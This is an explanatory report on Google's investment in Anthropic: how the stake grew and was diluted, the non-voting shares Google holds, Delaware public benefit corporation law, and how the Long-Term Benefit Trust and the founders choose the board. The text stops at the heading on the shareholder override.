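# Google's investment in Anthropic and its effect on Anthropic's independence and safety governance

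## What is Anthropic, and how much has Google invested in it?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence, including the Claude family of models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, owns more than an eighth of the company. Google also rents Anthropic the chips on which Claude runs and sells Claude to its cloud customers. Anthropic describes itself as a company with a safety mission, so Google's stake raises the question of whether a competitor's money can affect how carefully Anthropic builds and releases its models.

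Anthropic's legal form reflects that mission. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork required before it could sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. On paper, then, Anthropic's directors may hold back a profitable model because it looks dangerous, and shareholders knew this before they invested.

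Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is still far larger, with revenue of $127.58 billion in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. The two companies compete most directly for business customers. Google sells Gemini to many of the same enterprises that Anthropic wants for Claude, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

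### Owning a share of a company without a say in it

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and an economic interest, meaning a claim on the company's profits and value. A company can also issue shares that carry only one of these, and Anthropic has issued both kinds. Google's shares have the same economic rights as Anthropic's Nasdaq-traded shares, but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits.

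Google's percentage stake therefore measures how much Google gains or loses as Anthropic's value changes, not how much control it has over the company.

The gains are still large, and Alphabet records them long before any shares are sold. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Alphabet and Amazon book the increase on their existing stakes as profit, as Fortune (2026) explained in April. This is somewhat circular, because an investor that buys more shares at a higher price can help raise the value of those it already owns. Falling share prices reduce profit. Alphabet's net income dropped 24% in the third quarter of 2026 even though its operating income rose, largely because of an $8.66 billion loss on its shareholdings. That figure covers all its shareholdings, so Anthropic's part in the loss is unclear.

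An investor can influence a company through votes, board seats, contract terms, the company's dependence on supplies, and commercial incentives. Shareholders vote to elect directors and approve mergers, and a large enough shareholder can carry or block a decision. A board seat gives an investor more day-to-day access, because a director hears the company's plans early, can object to them in meetings, and helps choose the chief executive. Even an observer, who attends board meetings without voting, learns information that would be useful to a competitor.

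Contracts can also give influence to an investor with neither votes nor a board seat. A lender can withhold money until revenue reaches a set figure, or reserve the right to approve certain decisions. A supplier can have influence even without such terms. If a company cannot run its product without another firm's chips, its managers will hesitate to anger that firm, even if it never makes a threat.

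Commercial incentives are the hardest kind of influence to observe because they work without anyone making a request. If Anthropic's next billions in funding depend on how fast it grows, or if it has committed to years of heavy spending on computing, its managers have a reason to release a new model sooner, even if Google never asks them to. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the contracts give Anthropic's suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that the existence of those rights is no evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

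### Google's money, from 2023 to 2026

Google first invested in Anthropic in April 2023, putting in about $300 million, according to Fortune (2026). Larger investments followed. Stocktwits' *Google, Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions* reports that Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and another $1 billion in early 2025.

The size of Google's stake became public in March 2025, when The New York Times obtained court documents. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the documents showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion, owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send a board observer. Earlier that month, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, which includes the new investment.

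The court documents described a further $750 million that Google planned to invest in September 2025 as a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Those terms matter when a company's valuation is rising quickly, because a note that converts at an old share price yields many more shares than the same cash would buy at the new one. That same month, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion funding round at a valuation of $183 billion, three times its March valuation.

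Google made its biggest commitment to Anthropic on 24 April 2026. It would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The deal also included a large expansion of the computing capacity that Google provides. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* compared it with Amazon's announcement days earlier that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

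Google bought its first $10 billion of shares at a valuation of $350 billion. This was Anthropic's valuation in its February funding round, excluding the money raised in that round. Including that money, the valuation was $380 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Within five weeks of Google's purchase, on 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

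Published totals for Google's investment differ. In July Fortune counted $13.3 billion invested so far, the sum of the $300 million, the $2 billion, the $1 billion and April's $10 billion. In November Lichtenberg put Google's investment before the public offering at about $23 billion. The other $10 billion must have arrived in between or been left out of the July count. This fits Zinner's account, in which only $20 billion of the conditional $30 billion remained by the time of the offering.

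The missing $10 billion may have been part of the May round. Fortune (2026) reported that $15 billion of that round was money large cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon. Google is the most likely source of all or most of the remaining $10 billion, though Microsoft also had an outstanding commitment. The sums come to roughly $23 billion without the $750 million note and $24 billion with it, so either the published total leaves the note out or Google never paid it in that form.

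Google's latest purchase of Anthropic shares came with the company's public offering. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they started trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, including 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). On the same day, Anthropic closed a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Seven technology companies bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

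Google bought about 120 million shares in the placement for about $10 billion. In March 2026, a month before the $40 billion announcement, it had secured the right to make this purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The purchase counted toward the $40 billion and, as Zinner explained, reduced what Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google has therefore paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion, and about $33 billion in all since 2023.

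### Ten times the money, a slightly smaller share

Anthropic's final prospectus puts Google's stake at 13.4%, or 1.77 billion shares. An earlier figure of 13.7% still circulates. It comes from a 17 November draft that assumed a price of $74 a share and a smaller public offering (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The final figure is lower because Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares at $83, rather than 135 million at $74, and Anthropic sold more shares to other investors.

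At the offer price, Google's 1.77 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion, a paper gain of roughly $114 billion on the $33 billion it had invested. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, which put the stake's value at about $157 billion.

Here are the figures from the 2025 court documents beside those from the final prospectus. The stake's value in 2025 is 14% of the valuation at the time, and the 2026 valuation is the number of shares in existence multiplied by $83.

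| | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's total investment | a little over $3 billion | about $33 billion |
| Google's share of Anthropic | 14% | 13.4% |
| Anthropic's valuation | $61.5 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Value of Google's stake | about $8.6 billion | about $147 billion |

Google put in ten times as much money but ended up with a slightly smaller fraction of the company because of dilution. When a company issues new shares, existing holders have the same number of shares out of a larger total, so their percentages fall.

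The public offering is a good place to see this happen. If 1.77 billion shares are 13.4% of the company, there must be about 13.2 billion shares altogether. Roughly 1.27 billion of them were new: Anthropic sold 956 million to the public (leaving aside the underwriters' extra shares) and 313 million in the private placement. Without the new shares, and so without the 120 million that Google had just bought, Google held about 1.65 billion out of 11.9 billion, or 13.8%. Had it bought nothing in November, those 1.65 billion shares would have shrunk to 12.5% of the larger total. Spending $10 billion brought Google back up to 13.4%, still a little below where it started. (These are rounded numbers, and they treat notes that became shares at the listing as shares already.)

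The same thing had been going on since March 2025. In each funding round, the new investors' fraction of the company is roughly the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. That gives about 7% for the September 2025 round, 8% for February 2026 and 7% for May 2026. The public offering and private placement together added nearly 10%. A holder who began with 14% and bought nothing more would have kept 93% of that stake after the first round, 92% of what remained after the second, and so on:

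14% × 0.93 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 10%

Even this estimate is generous, since it leaves out any shares Anthropic issued to employees over the same period. Most of what Google bought after March 2025 kept its percentage stake from falling.

Anthropic's rising valuation also explains why later investments bought such small stakes. In April 2026, $10 billion was worth about 2.6% of Anthropic, based on a valuation of $390 billion that includes February's investment and Google's own. In November, the same sum bought 0.9%.

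Amazon benefited from buying earlier. It has invested about $18 billion, a little over half of Google's total, but owns 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Much of its investment was in convertible notes bought in 2023 and 2024, which convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A million dollars buys around 478,000 shares at $2.09, compared with 12,000 at $83.

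The 13.4% excludes the underwriters' 147 million extra shares, which bring Google's stake down to about 13.25%. It also counts only shares that already exist. News reports of the offering put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, and 13.4% of that would be $201 billion, far more than Google's shares are worth. The higher valuation presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised, to employees for example, but not yet issued. If those shares are counted, Google's stake is closer to 10%. The 14% from 2025 may have been calculated either way, so the small drop since then is less certain than the enormous rise in the stake's dollar value.

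Google's percentage could easily fall further. Amazon has converted only some of its notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic. Google would then own about 12% without having sold any shares.

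## What legal rights does Google have as a shareholder?

Google cannot vote on Anthropic's directors, on a merger, or on almost anything else that Anthropic puts to its shareholders. It does have narrower rights, some from its contracts with Anthropic and others from the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

### Google's terms before the offering

Court documents from 2025, which Anthropic filed in a US antitrust case against Google, showed that Google had no vote, board seat or board observer and could own no more than 15% of Anthropic. The New York Times concluded from these documents that the investment gave Google "little control over the company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

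Some other investors had more rights than Google. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's charter to work out how the seven board seats were divided just before the offering: holders of common shares elected two directors, the Trust elected four, and the last seat belonged to investors with voting preferred shares. (Start-up investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them a prior claim on the money if someone buys the company or it closes.) Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions, listed in an agreement that Anthropic had not published, needed the approval of either the director in that last seat or 61% of the board. An outside investor could therefore have a real say in Anthropic in those years, but Google's shares gave it none.

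Google also had a side letter with Anthropic, a private agreement that an investor signs with a company in addition to the share purchase. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership under merger law. According to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the letter gave Google the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to advise and address Anthropic about them. The companies signed the first version in October 2022, six months before the earliest investment that Fortune counts, and the most recent one in August 2024. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment.

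A right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto. If Anthropic were planning a large acquisition and this counted as a significant issue, Google would hear of the plan early and could argue against it, but Anthropic could still go ahead. However, a board observer mostly does the same thing, hearing of plans early and arguing about them. The Times' summary was accurate, since Google had no observer, but it made Google sound more distant from Anthropic's decisions than it was.

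The CMA described the letter as it stood in 2024. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter and signed new financing agreements with Google, so the consultation rights may have changed or ended.

### Five classes of shares

For the public offering, Anthropic replaced its common and preferred shares with five lettered classes. In this table, "general matters" are those Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a body, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

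| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
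| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners; Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

Class A and Class N shares differ in conversion rights as well as voting rights. If Google sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Class A shares do not convert into any other class.

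Anthropic also keeps votes away from former staff who join its rivals. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, Class E shares disappear if the employee holding them goes to work for a competitor. Class N's lack of a vote is a condition for business partners in general, not a special precaution against Google, since its holders include chipmakers such as Micron that sell no AI models.

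### The founders' controlling share

The Founder LLC's only members, for now, are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan.

The founders' Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote. If Anthropic issued more Class A shares, the new and existing holders would divide the same 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning to buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements, such as having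 a majority of independent directors.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with ten or more votes each, and they lose that control as they sell or donate the shares. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to donate 80% of them. A founder would keep a say in how the LLC votes even after donating 98%.

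If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, Anthropic's rules require that share's votes to be split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes go in favour too, so the public in effect decides the matter. This would probably be rare because, if each of the seven founders has one vote in the LLC, a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure or a choice among more than two options.

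The Class F share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, which would require five to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company through this share more or less indefinitely, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. In either case, outside investors would not control the company.

Google has lost less by holding non-voting shares than it might seem, because the founders can now always outvote the other outside investors. Before the offering, some outside investors could elect a director and Google could not.

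### Google's votes, and a buyer's

Google cannot vote its 1.77 billion shares on general matters. That would not change if the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share lapsed, because Class N shares stay non-voting for as long as Google holds them.

Google's shares would gain votes if it sold them. After the offering, there were about 8.6 billion Class A shares. That is the total of roughly 13.35 billion shares, including the underwriters' extra ones, minus 4.75 billion Class N shares. Google has 1.77 billion of the Class N shares, Amazon has about 1.94 billion, and the other buyers in the private placement took 0.19 billion. Anthropic put the remaining 0.85 billion into its Public Benefit Fund.

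Now suppose that Google sold everything to one unaffiliated buyer. All 1.77 billion shares would become Class A, and the buyer's part of the Class A vote would be

1.77 ÷ (8.6 + 1.77) ≈ 17%

Since all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, the buyer's part of the whole would be

17% × 49.9% ≈ 8.5%

The count of Class A shares is an estimate. The result would be slightly higher if some partners hold Class N shares from earlier rounds, and lower if the total of 13.35 billion leaves out the Public Benefit Fund's shares. Either way, it stays between about 8% and 9%.

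A buyer with 8.5% of the vote could not defeat the founders, whose single Class F share carries 50.1%. If the founders were deadlocked, however, the Class A votes would settle the matter, and the buyer would have about 17% of them. If the Class F share had lapsed, the buyer would have 17% of all the votes. That could matter a good deal in an election for the seats that the Trust does not fill, since many small shareholders never vote.

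None of this would give Google a vote. It could not move the shares to a subsidiary and vote them there, because a subsidiary is an affiliate. A buyer that had promised to vote as Google wished might not count as unaffiliated. Google would also more likely sell gradually on the stock market, which would spread the votes among thousands of holders.

### Votes that Delaware law guarantees

The phrase "except as otherwise required by law" in Anthropic's prospectus refers mainly to section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Under that section, a company must get approval from a majority of a class of shares before changing its charter in a way that harms that class's particular rights, even if those shares normally have no vote.

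The most valuable of these rights for Google is conversion, the rule that turns Class N shares into Class A shares on a sale. Without it, few people would want to buy Google's shares at full price. If Anthropic tried to abolish the rule, the Class N holders could reject the change.

Google could not block such a change alone. It has about 37% of Class N on the figures above, or 45% if the Public Benefit Fund's shares do not count. Amazon has slightly more than Google. Together they have well over half, so they could block the change. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes into Class N shares, Amazon alone would have more than half of the class.

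Delaware's courts interpret the right to a class vote narrowly. In a 2024 case involving Fox and Snap, holders of Snap's non-voting shares argued that they were entitled to a class vote on a charter change that shielded company officers from certain lawsuits. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a class vote protects only rights specific to that class, while the right to sue belonged to every share. By the same logic, Google would probably get no vote if Anthropic changed its public benefit purpose, because that would affect all shareholders in the same way.

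The right also only lets Google help block charter changes that would damage its own shares. Google cannot initiate a charter change, because Delaware law requires the board to propose one before shareholders vote on it.

### Google's access to information

As a shareholder in a listed company, Google receives Anthropic's public financial reports, which are available to everyone. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute also gives shareholders, including those without votes, the right to inspect certain company records, such as the minutes of board meetings. The shareholder needs a proper purpose connected with its interest as a shareholder, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. It could not use this right to find out when a competitor plans to release its next model. The company can also require confidentiality before providing records.

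Investors in private companies usually negotiate for more than this in a contract called an investors' rights agreement. Anthropic had not published its agreement by early October, so loops could only guess at the contents. Three weeks later, the agreement appeared among the 33 exhibits to the prospectus, Rijo reported.

Agreements of this type typically entitle large investors to regular accounts and a budget. The standard American template lets the company withhold information from an investor that competes with it, and ends the right to accounts when the company goes public, since its public reports then contain the same information. If Anthropic's agreement follows the template, it no longer gives Google much more than an ordinary shareholder has. The consultation rights in the side letter would be considerably more useful to Google, if they still exist.

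### The limit on Google's ownership

The agreement for November's private placement set a separate limit on Google's ownership. If buying the full $10 billion of shares would have taken Google past a certain percentage, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a "rollover note", according to EconoTimes. Such a note carries no vote and does not count as ownership unless it converts into shares.

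EconoTimes gives no figure for the threshold. Google's whole $10 billion went into shares, so the threshold must be above the 13.4% that Google ended up with, at least by the contract's method of counting.

The cap on Google's stake may still be the 15% from the court documents. If so, starting from 13.25%, Google could buy roughly 270 million newly issued shares before reaching the cap. Those shares would cost nearly $23 billion at the offer price, but only $10 billion of Google's commitment remains. That $10 billion would take Google past 15% only if it paid less than about $37 per share.

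These limits can be looser than they sound. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, yet Amazon owned 14.6% after the offering. Presumably the cap applies only to shares from a particular agreement, or counts them differently. More importantly, an ownership limit backed by a note restricts Google's percentage of Anthropic but not how much money Google can put in. Anthropic could take another $50 billion from Google as debt without changing that percentage, and owing a competitor that much would still be a concern.

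### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders

A shareholder without votes can still go to court. eBay was in a position rather like Google's when it owned 28.4% of craigslist, the classified-advertising website, and had launched a competing site. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, set up defences to keep eBay from gaining more influence, arguing that they were protecting a culture of community service from a shareholder that cared about profit. eBay sued, and in 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the most important of those defences. The judge held that the directors of a for-profit corporation could not justify a policy that openly aimed not to maximise its value for shareholders.

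(eBay's shares did have votes, but its two opponents could always outvote it. It won as a plaintiff.)

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) three years later. Section 362 of its corporation law defines the balance a PBC must strike, and section 365 requires directors to strike it. If craigslist had been a PBC with community service as its stated purpose, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended that purpose openly, although a court might still have objected to their methods.

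In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the larger example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis argues that the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell even if they had considered Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

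Section 365 also contains the most important protection for safety decisions. Directors who balance profit against the other interests meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose Anthropic's board delays a new Claude model for three months because tests suggest it could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems. The delay costs $5 billion in revenue, and a shareholder sues. The directors would need to show that they had read the test results, considered the cost, and had no personal stake in the delay, such as shares in a competitor. The shareholder would then have to persuade the court that no sensible person could have made the same choice, which is close to impossible when the reason for the delay is a documented danger to hospitals.

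Delaware's courts already defer heavily to directors of ordinary corporations, and a careful lawyer could defend the same delay as good for the company's reputation and so for its long-run profits. But Anthropic's directors do not need that argument, because they can admit that they accepted a permanent loss to prevent harm to other people without it counting against them.

The deference protects a reckless board just as well, up to a point. If the directors had read the same test results, judged the risk small and the benefits large, and released the model on schedule, they could rely on the same three conditions. The statute leaves a board almost as free to put profit ahead of safety as to put safety first.

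### Who can sue to enforce the balance

People whom Anthropic's models might harm cannot sue under these provisions, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue the board for failing to balance interests as the law requires. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is the smaller amount.

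For Anthropic, the $2 million threshold is much lower than the two percent one. At the offer price, two percent of the company was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought around 24,000 shares. Several shareholders can also combine their holdings to meet the threshold.

Google qualifies easily. Section 367 refers to outstanding shares and does not require voting rights, so Class N shares count. Google's 13.25% stake would pass even the stricter of the two tests.

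The Trust does not qualify on its own. It owns one Class T share, which is far less than 2% of the total and has no claim on profits that would give it a market value. Although Anthropic created the Trust to look after its mission, the Trust would need the help of a friendly shareholder to enforce that mission in court under this section. The Trust's main power is choosing directors.

An obvious objection is that the duty to consider the public is supposed to restrain investors, but only investors can enforce it. Neither Google nor a pension fund would have a financial reason to sue a board for putting profit ahead of the public.

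The complaint is right about a board that wants to give in to investors. If Anthropic's directors rushed out a dangerous model to satisfy their backers, the investors who wanted it would be unlikely to object, and anyone who sued would face the deference that section 365 gives directors. Under the same section, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic has the liability shield that most Delaware companies adopt, the directors would then owe no damages, and a successful plaintiff could expect at most an order to change course.

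Still, not every investor is after money. The $2 million threshold for suing is low enough for a well-paid employee or a charity to meet. Rijo found that two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares. They still own the shares, so they could sue if their holdings are large enough. Anthropic's founders have promised to donate most of their stock, and doing so should increase the number of shareholders who might care more about the mission than the share price.

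Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty, but this matters much less when the board wants to resist an investor. If the investor sues, the directors can use the duty as their defence. If Google went to court over a delayed model, as eBay did over craigslist, it would face a statute that Delaware wrote for this kind of dispute.

Google could also, in theory, sue on the grounds that Anthropic was releasing models too quickly and neglecting the public. As a competitor, Google would gain from slowing Anthropic down. But a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must be fit to represent the other shareholders, and section 367 does not change that requirement. Google would have trouble meeting it because it sells Gemini to Anthropic's customers.

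Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the balancing duty. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range in its last draft prospectus. Investors may not have minded the duty, or they may have doubted that the board would ever use it at their expense. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Delaware law will protect the directors whichever way they decide, so their choice will depend greatly on who they are.

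## Who chooses Anthropic's directors, and can shareholders undo that?

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' controlling share lets them choose the other three. Shareholders can end the Trust against the trustees' wishes, but only with a majority so large that Google and Amazon would struggle to assemble it. Those two companies' shares may not count towards that majority.

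### Why Anthropic created the Trust

PBC status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't give them an incentive to. In most companies, shareholders elect the whole board and vote out directors who keep disappointing them. If Anthropic worked this way, shareholders could replace its board at the next annual meeting for lawfully holding back a dangerous model.

In 2023, Anthropic announced its answer, the Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five "financially disinterested" members. A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares would lose no money if delaying a model cost the company $5 billion.

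The Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. In the more familiar kind of trust, trustees look after property for named people, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. The Trust's aim is Anthropic's own public benefit purpose, and its main asset is the single Class T share.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers so that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. The trustees therefore cannot pursue safety without regard to profit. Delaware law already requires the directors to strike a similar balance.

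The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so the 2023 trust agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. The holding period would stop an activist investor from suing soon after buying shares, but Google has been a shareholder since 2023. "Equity" usually includes non-voting shares, so Google might qualify, perhaps together with Amazon.

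Google would have a weak case. It would have to argue that the trustees had neglected profit, one of the two things they must balance, and the trustees could point to the people they have put on the board: a co-founder of Netflix, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and the head of the drugmaker Novartis. A court that ruled against the trustees would order them to do their job properly rather than abolish the Trust.

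### How trustees get their seats

Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on who joins them. Shareholders have no part in that vote, but the trustees consult Anthropic before choosing a new member, as the company explained when Richard Fontaine joined in 2025.

Anthropic picked the first five trustees, since there were no trustees yet to elect them. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah and Kanika Bahl, who both ran global health organisations; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson, who ran a charity. People who owe their position to a company's founders may be slow to oppose them and may elect like-minded successors.

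This worry has weakened over time. Only Shah, who chairs the Trust, remains from the original five. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch, lists the other trustees in late October 2026 as Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke already had a long career and a public reputation when Anthropic announced his appointment in July, and he does not need the founders' goodwill. The consultation with Anthropic is a more lasting concern because it lets the company argue against a candidate it expects to be difficult.

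Mowshowitz considers the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four trustees cover national security and public policy well, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Christiano was known for that research, but he left the Trust in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

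Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so the present members can do part of the job without technical expertise. Bernanke can judge whether somebody is honest and stands up to pressure without understanding how a language model works. But trustees also have to decide whether to keep the directors they have. Suppose the board releases a model after Anthropic's staff disagree about a test result. The trustees would need to understand the disagreement to judge whether the directors acted sensibly, and at the moment they would probably have to ask somebody else to explain it.

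### The seven directors

The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Under the 2023 plan, it would cover a majority of the board within four years. The trustees first used the right in May 2024, when they elected Jay Kreps, a software executive. Reed Hastings of Netflix followed a year later, and by May 2026 the trustees had added Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. That briefly filled all four of their seats, but Kreps resigned on 22 May. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

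This was the board in late October 2026:

| Director | Position or background | Who elects the director |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president and co-founder | Shareholders in the general vote |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder | Shareholders in the general vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Shareholders in the general vote |
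| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
| Empty seat | Jay Kreps until May 2026 | The Trust |

Razavi still holds the board seat that investors with preferred shares used to fill, but the founders can now choose who holds it. It was the only seat that outside investors controlled.

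The board cannot weaken the Trust by adding seats. According to the first public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors elected by the Trust must make up a majority of the board's authorised members. If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the Trust would elect at least five.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. The trustees cannot reject a plan themselves, but they can replace directors until the board drops it. The charter in force before the offering also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, which loops supposes is its purpose.

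With one Trust seat empty, the board has six directors and can split three against three, with the Trust's choices on one side and everyone else on the other. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. As long as that rule applied, the empty seat let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decide such a split in favor of the directors the Trust had not chosen.

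### The seat that employees can decide

The Trust fully controls only three of its four seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for the fourth, which Anthropic calls "designated". If it does, Anthropic's employees vote on the question. They also vote if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and disputes over the designated seat are one such issue. The co-founders hold none of those shares, so they cannot vote as employees.

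Suppose the trustees become convinced that Anthropic is releasing models too quickly and choose a strict former regulator for the designated seat, but the committee rejects her. Employees then vote on her, and many of them own Anthropic shares that would fall in value if releases slowed. If they reject her too, the trustees presumably have to find someone more acceptable or leave the seat empty. Until the seat is filled, the trustees' other three directors are a minority of the seven.

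Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the number of seats supports this. The founders decide three seats, and a designated director whom the employees prefer to the trustees' choice would fill a fourth.

The nominating committee is supposed to be a check on the Trust, but its membership gives the founders part of that check. As a controlled company, Anthropic doesn't have to leave nominations to independent directors, and it has put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so the Trust's directors could probably replace her if all four of their seats were filled, but they would lack the votes if one were empty.

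OpenAI's experience offers a reasonable argument for involving the employees. In November 2023 the directors of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they replaced the board's majority during a dispute. An employee vote on one director would at least show them where the staff stood before employees began threatening to resign.

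Google takes no part in this check, because it has no seat on the committee and no employee shares.

### The shareholder override

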